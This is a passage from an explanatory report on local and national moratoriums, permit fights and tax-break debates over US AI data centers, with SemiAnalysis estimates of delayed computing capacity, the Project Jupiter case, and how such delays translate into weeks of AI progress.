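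Hinojosa has sounded more conciliatory since winning. "It is not that I hate data centers," she told CNN, adding that she hated the way they were "taking advantage of Texas". But analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen expect Abbott's late permits to make Democrats press her for a firm stand. Developers have a strong reason to seek permits before January because her promise covers only new permits.

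### Pauses, conditions and tax breaks

The best argument for a moratorium is that a town may have no suitable rules when a developer arrives. Without a pause, officials have to judge a huge campus under zoning written for warehouses, or write new rules while the application is pending. Brookings accepts that communities may need this time, but argues that a pause achieves little unless officials use it to gather data, make developers more transparent and negotiate terms with residents. It also expects moratoriums to do little to slow projects already under way. Texas gathered data while permitting was paused, then resumed permitting without publishing the results.

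Officials can also let a project proceed on conditions, such as requiring the developer to pay for grid upgrades, study its water use, disclose its environmental effects or fund local services. Barkin and colleagues looked at 20 nominees for governor before the midterms and found that nine wanted a pause on construction and 11 wanted conditions. Each position had about equal support from the two parties. Barkin and colleagues worry much less about conditions than about pauses, because a developer can meet conditions and keep building.

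Placing conditions on data centers also suits residents who mainly want protection from higher bills or water shortages. The Rainey Center, a policy organization, found that 66% of voters supported requiring a community benefits agreement before construction begins. Such an agreement commits the developer to specified payments or protections for local people.

Under this approach, conditions can go unenforced or fail to address the harm. Most agreements with a single town can't address wholesale electricity prices, for example. Hundreds of different local rulebooks also add time and expense, as Aton noted. Federal law could set a common minimum. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which addresses data centers' effect on electricity bills, has advanced in the House. In the Rainey Center's poll, 61% wanted Congress to make the industry's voluntary pledge to cover its costs legally binding.

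Ending tax breaks has unusually broad political support. In Texas, both Abbott and Hinojosa called for it, and 23 state senators back a repeal bill, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee. The state would keep revenue it now gives up to some of the world's richest companies. The objection is that developers might choose another state, which is plausible because Gargano and Giacoletti found that incentives change where companies build. For the same reason, repeal in one state would probably have little effect on the country's total computing power.

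Congress could instead limit local governments' power to refuse data centers. The argument for this is that the whole country benefits from computing power while one town puts up with the noise and construction, so each town has a reason to refuse a project even if the country would be better off with it. But this is also a good argument for paying the town properly, and overriding local votes would deepen the distrust that drives much of the opposition.

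Federal limits on communities' power to block data centers also look politically difficult. President Trump has attacked communities that block them, TechRadar reported, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. The Rainey Center found that 48% of voters would put local concerns about electricity and water first even if more data centers went overseas, while 28% preferred to make it easier to build in the United States.

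### Developers' concessions

Some companies have started to offer better terms. According to Barkin and colleagues, Amazon Web Services and Google have begun to drop the nondisclosure agreements that made residents suspicious, and some developers now offer credits toward household electricity bills. Their example of bill credits is from Australia, however, so it doesn't show that American developers commonly offer them.

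It's unclear how often concessions win approval. Saline Township accepted a $14 million settlement only after the developer sued, and the promise of a large tax payment didn't persuade residents of Matthews, North Carolina.

In a survey for the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, researchers asked people who didn't support a local data center how much money would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% said they would need more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to each of Saline Township's roughly 2,200 residents would cost about $22 million, or around 0.14% of the reported $16 billion value of the data center project there. Developers could afford to pay residents far more than that.

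However, these people might respond differently to a real payment than to a hypothetical one, and paying the median price would leave half of them unsatisfied. The holdouts are also likely to be the residents who come to hearings, collect signatures and sue. Direct payments might still work better than the usual offer of tax revenue, which many households never notice.

### A national moratorium and the pace of AI

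The broadest proposal in Congress, a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would pause construction of AI data centers nationwide. It covers facilities with peak loads above 20 megawatts that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, as well as facilities used to develop or run AI models at scale. The pause would last until Congress passes legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

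In July, a moratorium on data centers had few supporters in Congress, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026). Later that month, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, threatened a nationwide moratorium if Congress didn't adopt guardrails, according to *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026). On November 17, a group of current and incoming House Democrats, including Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, urged passage of the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill. Trump supports building more data centers and could veto the bill, so it is unlikely to become law soon even with Democrats in control of Congress.

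Most local moratoriums are meant to protect residents, and any effect on AI is incidental. The national bill, by contrast, would pause construction until Congress regulates AI. For people who think AI is advancing too quickly, one attraction is that the government could enforce a construction ban more easily than a limit on research, because large data centers are hard to hide. Another is that companies that wanted to resume building would have a reason to help pass safety legislation instead of fighting it.

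The main objection is that the pause would apply only in the United States. Brookings reports that many members of Congress reject slowing development because they fear losing the lead in AI to China. American companies could also build more data centers abroad. Brookings argues more generally that slowing construction won't stop the demand for computing power, although companies can't train models on capacity that nobody can build. A construction pause would also leave existing data centers running, so AI companies could keep using them to improve their models.

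The public backlash also probably doesn't amount to support for slowing AI. Annenberg found that opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months, while views of AI's effect on the country barely changed. Heavy AI users were nearly as likely as nonusers to oppose a data center in their area (60% versus 64%). At the November 17 press conference, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about electricity costs, pollution and strain on the grid. If developers solved those problems, a movement to slow AI could lose many of its allies. It might find others, since 68% of Annenberg's respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

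## How much computing capacity is being lost

To find out how much computing power opponents are delaying, researchers have to judge whether each site would have opened on time without opposition. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tried to do this and found that local moratoriums are delaying little of the capacity due in 2027, but it considers the capacity due in 2028 much less secure.

### How a site-by-site audit works

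SemiAnalysis tracks more than 5,000 data centers through permits, property records, public-records requests, power data and satellite images. The images show whether developers are building what the paperwork allows. In September 2025, for example, an executive said that a 50-megawatt building in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius was nearly ready, but satellite images in mid-December showed that the chillers for half of it were still not in place (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*).

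SemiAnalysis treats a project as speculative until its developer has at least two of three things: land, a power source and approved permits. A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to opening, so the firm expects many projects announced for 2026 to open in 2028 or later.

A moratorium delays a project only if it covers the site, stops a permit the developer still needs, and lasts past the date the developer needs that permit. Most moratoriums don't meet all three conditions.

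### From 1.5 GW to 5.8 GW

In September 2026, Barkin and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that about 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW in areas with local restrictions faced delay. They said most of the rest already had legal protection or wouldn't need the affected approval until the pause had ended.

By mid-October the estimate had risen to 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, spread over just three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The estimate excludes the freeze on Texas environmental permits. For comparison, SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to come online in 2027, apparently in the US alone, since it expects 33.8 GW in its top 20 states and more than 50 GW worldwide.

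Three delayed projects is very few for more than 300 moratoriums. One reason is that many towns and counties adopt moratoriums when no developer is about to build there. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no data centers and only early-stage proposals in four Indiana counties with moratoriums. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide freeze, had less than 5 megawatts planned.

The 2.3 GW figure covers only moratoriums. Opponents also delay projects through lawsuits, zoning votes and objections to air permits, so the total effect of local opposition is probably larger.

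On November 1, two days before the midterms, Barkin and colleagues called 2027 largely secure because builders had already started on about three quarters of the capacity due in the top 20 states. They were more worried about 2028. They expected the United States to add 62.2 GW that year, nearly 30% of it in Texas, and construction had not begun on most of the total. States that might impose a pause would contain about 30 GW of the 2028 capacity if the candidate who favored a pause won in every state where one was running, and 5.7 GW if the less restrictive candidates won. In either case, much less capacity than that would be late.

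In the midterm elections, Texas, Ohio and Georgia chose governors who had promised to pause or slow data center construction. These states have more than 40% of planned US capacity, according to an Evercore estimate cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The bank UBS estimated that about 30% of the capacity due in 2028 was at risk of a pause. An index of semiconductor stocks fell 12.2% on November 5, as Sean (2026) reported in *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing*.

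On November 13, SemiAnalysis revised its forecast to include a delay to 5.8 GW of capacity that had been due between the second half of 2027 and the first half of 2028. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) attributes the whole delay to the election, while *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives no cause. Both report that regulatory setbacks further reduced the forecast for 2028, without saying by how much.

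It's therefore unclear how much of the 5.8 GW is due to regulation. The estimate presumably reflects restrictions that SemiAnalysis expects from the new governors, or developers and lenders holding back in anticipation of them, since an election doesn't stop construction by itself. The forecast came out on the day Governor Abbott's office cleared the way for Texas to resume issuing permits. The delay could shrink if Hinojosa compromises after taking office in January, or grow if she imposes a long moratorium.

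### The dispute over 2026

Other analysts have been much more pessimistic than SemiAnalysis. In spring 2026, several news outlets reported that developers would delay or cancel half of the US data centers due that year. The claim came from figures by Sightline Climate, which counted about 12 GW due and only about 5 GW under construction. In June, The Register reported that the investment bank Jefferies also put the share at half, with 12 GW under construction out of 24 GW scheduled.

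Sightline and Jefferies agree on the fraction, but one's estimate of the capacity under construction is more than twice the other's. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline misses many sites, because the two biggest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for their own use. SemiAnalysis expected the country to add 21 GW during 2026.

They also disagree about which projects to count. The company Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images showed no physical progress. A count based on announcements would record those 300 MW as delayed, but SemiAnalysis would say that nobody should have expected them in 2026.

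Computing capacity can grow rapidly even when many announced projects are delayed. Sightline's own analyst said in February that 2026 was on track to beat the previous year's record of nearly 6 GW brought online, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Jefferies warned that developers hadn't begun substantial construction on as much as 80% of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028. SemiAnalysis's forecast is more optimistic, but its November figures show a similarly small share under way, about 25 GW of the 2027 capacity out of roughly 96 GW for the two years together.

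In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues defended their forecast by noting that over six months, their estimate of hyperscalers' own construction for 2026 had changed by about 1%, and their estimate for data centers that companies lease to others by less than 5%. This is decent evidence that delays weren't surprising them. Opposition could still have had an effect, because a forecast that already allows for zoning fights won't change when those fights happen.

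SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest. It sells its data center forecasts to hyperscalers, chip suppliers and investors, according to its *Datacenter Industry Model*. Its free articles advertise these forecasts. The customers need accurate numbers, but many also profit from a construction boom. Outsiders can't check the audit without the full list of sites. In its favor, SemiAnalysis has published bad news for its customers, including the November cut.

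SemiAnalysis's forecasts are higher than at least one competitor's. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) forecasts that data centers worldwide will add just over 100 GW in five years. SemiAnalysis expects about half of that in 2027 alone.

### Project Jupiter

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opponents often stop speculative projects but rarely slow well-funded ones already under way. Their main exception is Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. STACK Infrastructure is developing it for Oracle as part of Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI and its partners.

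The developers planned to generate all the power on site with two groups of gas turbines. Under air pollution rules, a plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a "major source" and faces a stricter review. In November 2025 the developers applied for two separate permits, each with a limit just under 250 tons. State regulators calculated in December that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388, so the proposed limits would be hard to enforce.

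Under the public schedule, construction was to start in late 2025 and operations in late 2026. In March 2026, regulators postponed their decision by three months, to July 21, and ordered a public hearing. They cited about 7,155 public comments and the developers' plan to amend the applications. In April, Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons a year.

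The fuel cells still needed gas, and the only source was a pipeline that nobody had built. The pipeline company, Transwestern, had promised service by August 15, 2026, and had asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for expedited approval. Three things went wrong:

- On March 20, New Mexico's land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land.
- On April 13, FERC's staff objected that the state's historic preservation office hadn't signed off. Environmental groups also asked to join the case.
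- The deadline to fix the problem passed on May 13. Two days later FERC opened a full review and demanded a study of routes that avoid state land. Transwestern replied that no viable alternative existed.

SemiAnalysis moved its estimate of first power from 2027 to 2029. In June, Oracle was still telling investors it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. By late September, it had taken steps to protect itself from the cost of delays, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026).

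Local opposition caused only part of the delay. Residents' comments helped bring about the hearing and the three-month postponement, but the developers had also left themselves little margin under the pollution limit and hadn't secured specific turbines. The longest part of the delay came from the pipeline, mainly because of a state agency's refusal and a missing approval. Still, without the public pressure, the developers might have got their turbine permits in April, and regulators might have been quicker to help. The case also shows that a modest delay can seriously set back a project that depends on several approvals with fixed deadlines.

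### How developers adapt

Large developers expect to lose some sites, so they acquire land in several places. They often withdraw before a vote they seem likely to lose, because a public defeat would encourage opponents elsewhere. They can then redesign the project, move it to a friendlier county or choose former industrial land that needs fewer approvals. One developer that met resistance in Memphis moved its project across the state line, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*.

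Some companies also spend money to build local goodwill before they need it. Microsoft put $31 million into a water reuse plant in Quincy and leases it back to the city for $10 a year.

Canceled projects have many potential replacements. By June 2026, large customers had asked to connect more than 1,000 GW to the US grid. SemiAnalysis considers most of these requests speculative, but they mean that other developers are competing for any customer or equipment that a canceled project frees up. A spare site helps most when the developer has already secured power and permits for it. A developer starting again with empty land could lose years.

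The grid is a bigger obstacle than land in many places. In several metropolitan areas, a new grid connection takes seven to ten years. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) estimates that the US adds only about 15 GW of dependable generating capacity a year for all users, and that spare capacity will run out by 2027. It projects that on-site power will supply well over half of new data centers in the country from 2028.

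SemiAnalysis reported that manufacturers had firm orders for 75 GW of on-site power equipment for AI by about September 2026. Only about 3 GW of US computing capacity was due to be running on such equipment by the end of that year, so most of the ordered equipment is still to be built.

On-site power usually needs an air permit and a gas pipeline, and both held up Project Jupiter. Many of the largest on-site projects are planned for Texas because permits have been easier to get there, so a permit freeze in Texas could reduce computing capacity more in 2028 than hundreds of small-town moratoriums have so far.

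### From gigawatts to weeks

One way to judge these delays is by how long the industry takes to add the same capacity. If the United States adds 38 GW evenly over 2027, it gains about 0.73 GW a week. A loss of 2.3 GW would then equal 6% of the year's additions, or about three weeks' worth.

The table repeats the calculation for larger delays. The 5.8 GW was due over a period covering half of 2027 and half of 2028, so it is better compared with about 50 GW than with 38 GW. The last row is a hypothetical case in which every Texas project runs six months late, leaving the country about 9 GW short at the end of 2028.

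| Capacity delayed | US additions it is compared with | Share | Weeks of additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 GW | 38 GW in 2027 | 6% | 3 |
| 5.8 GW | 38 GW in 2027 | 15% | 8 |
| 5.8 GW | about 50 GW, mid-2027 to mid-2028 | 12% | 6 |
| 9 GW | 62.2 GW in 2028 | 14% | 7 to 8 |

These calculations assume that each gigawatt supports the same amount of computing, that nobody replaces the lost capacity elsewhere, and that SemiAnalysis's forecasts are right. If the industry builds much less than SemiAnalysis forecasts, each lost gigawatt is a larger share of new capacity. TechInsights forecasts average additions of just over 20 GW a year worldwide, and at that rate 2.3 GW would be nearly six weeks of additions.

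The losses look smaller compared with all the computing power companies will already have. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) estimates the world's total data center capacity through 2024 at about 50 GW. Adding 21 GW for the United States in 2026 and 50 GW for the world in 2027 gives more than 120 GW, even without the capacity that opened in 2025 or outside the United States in 2026. The 5.8 GW is less than 5% of that total, although the total includes data centers that don't run AI.

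Losing three weeks of additions to computing capacity would probably delay AI progress by less than three weeks, because progress also comes from better algorithms and training data. If half of progress came from improvements that needed no extra computing power, a three-week loss would set AI back by about a week and a half, and a six-week loss by about three weeks. Half is only an illustration, and the true share is hard to estimate because researchers use a lot of computing power to find better algorithms.

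### When a lost site doesn't matter

Computing power requires both data centers and chips, so the scarcer of the two limits how much is usable. Suppose developers finish 38 GW of data centers in a year when chipmakers supply enough chips for only 35 GW. Losing 2.3 GW of data centers would leave 35.7 GW, still enough to run every chip.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel think memory and processor chips may replace data centers and power as the main limit on the growth of computing power in 2027 or 2028. A speaker in a talk published by InfoQ expected AI to take the vast majority of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's capacity for one of its most advanced types of chip, leaving less for smartphones.

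Money may be even scarcer. In its November update, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2028 by 28%, to $758 billion. It attributed the cut mainly to slower revenue growth at AI companies and more cautious investors, and less to the 5.8 GW delay. Much of the cut reflects lower prices, so the percentage cut in the number of chips should be smaller. 456X Semi-AI reports that SemiAnalysis still expects the total area of AI chips produced to grow by 80% in 2028. SemiAnalysis also expects the power needs of future chips to rise more slowly than it had thought, so each gigawatt should support more chips.

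If investors are reluctant to pay for new data centers, some of the projects that residents block would have failed anyway. But opposition can also make investors more reluctant. A lender that fears a two-year permit fight may charge more or refuse the loan. SemiAnalysis would then be counting part of the effect of opposition as a financing problem.

### Who would go without

AI companies can move many chips between training, research experiments and serving customers, so a delay doesn't necessarily slow training. A company short of capacity could raise prices or limit customers' use to protect its research, or cut research to keep serving customers if it needed the revenue. Serving customers is easier to spread over many smaller sites, while the largest training runs benefit from many chips close together. Losing a giant campus could therefore hurt training more than the campus's share of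 national capacity suggests.

Some companies would also lose more than others. Hyperscalers have spare sites, cash and long experience with local officials. Smaller cloud companies have fewer alternatives, and investors are already most cautious about projects without a hyperscaler behind them. OpenAI looks relatively exposed, since both Saline Township and Project Jupiter are part of its expansion through Oracle. Opposition that delays the industry as a whole by a few weeks could delay one lab by many months, though its competitors might buy the chips it couldn't use.

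Some capacity could move abroad. SemiAnalysis's forecasts for 2027 imply that other countries will add at least 12 GW, and sites there could install chips that American sites aren't ready to receive. That would reduce the effect of local opposition on worldwide AI progress, but it would move some computing power out of the United States. Moving abroad wouldn't necessarily avoid restrictions, because governments in other parts of the world have also adopted moratoriums, according to *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026). Foreign sites also need power, financing and several years of preparation, so they are a better substitute for projects due in 2029 than for a campus that loses its permit in 2027.
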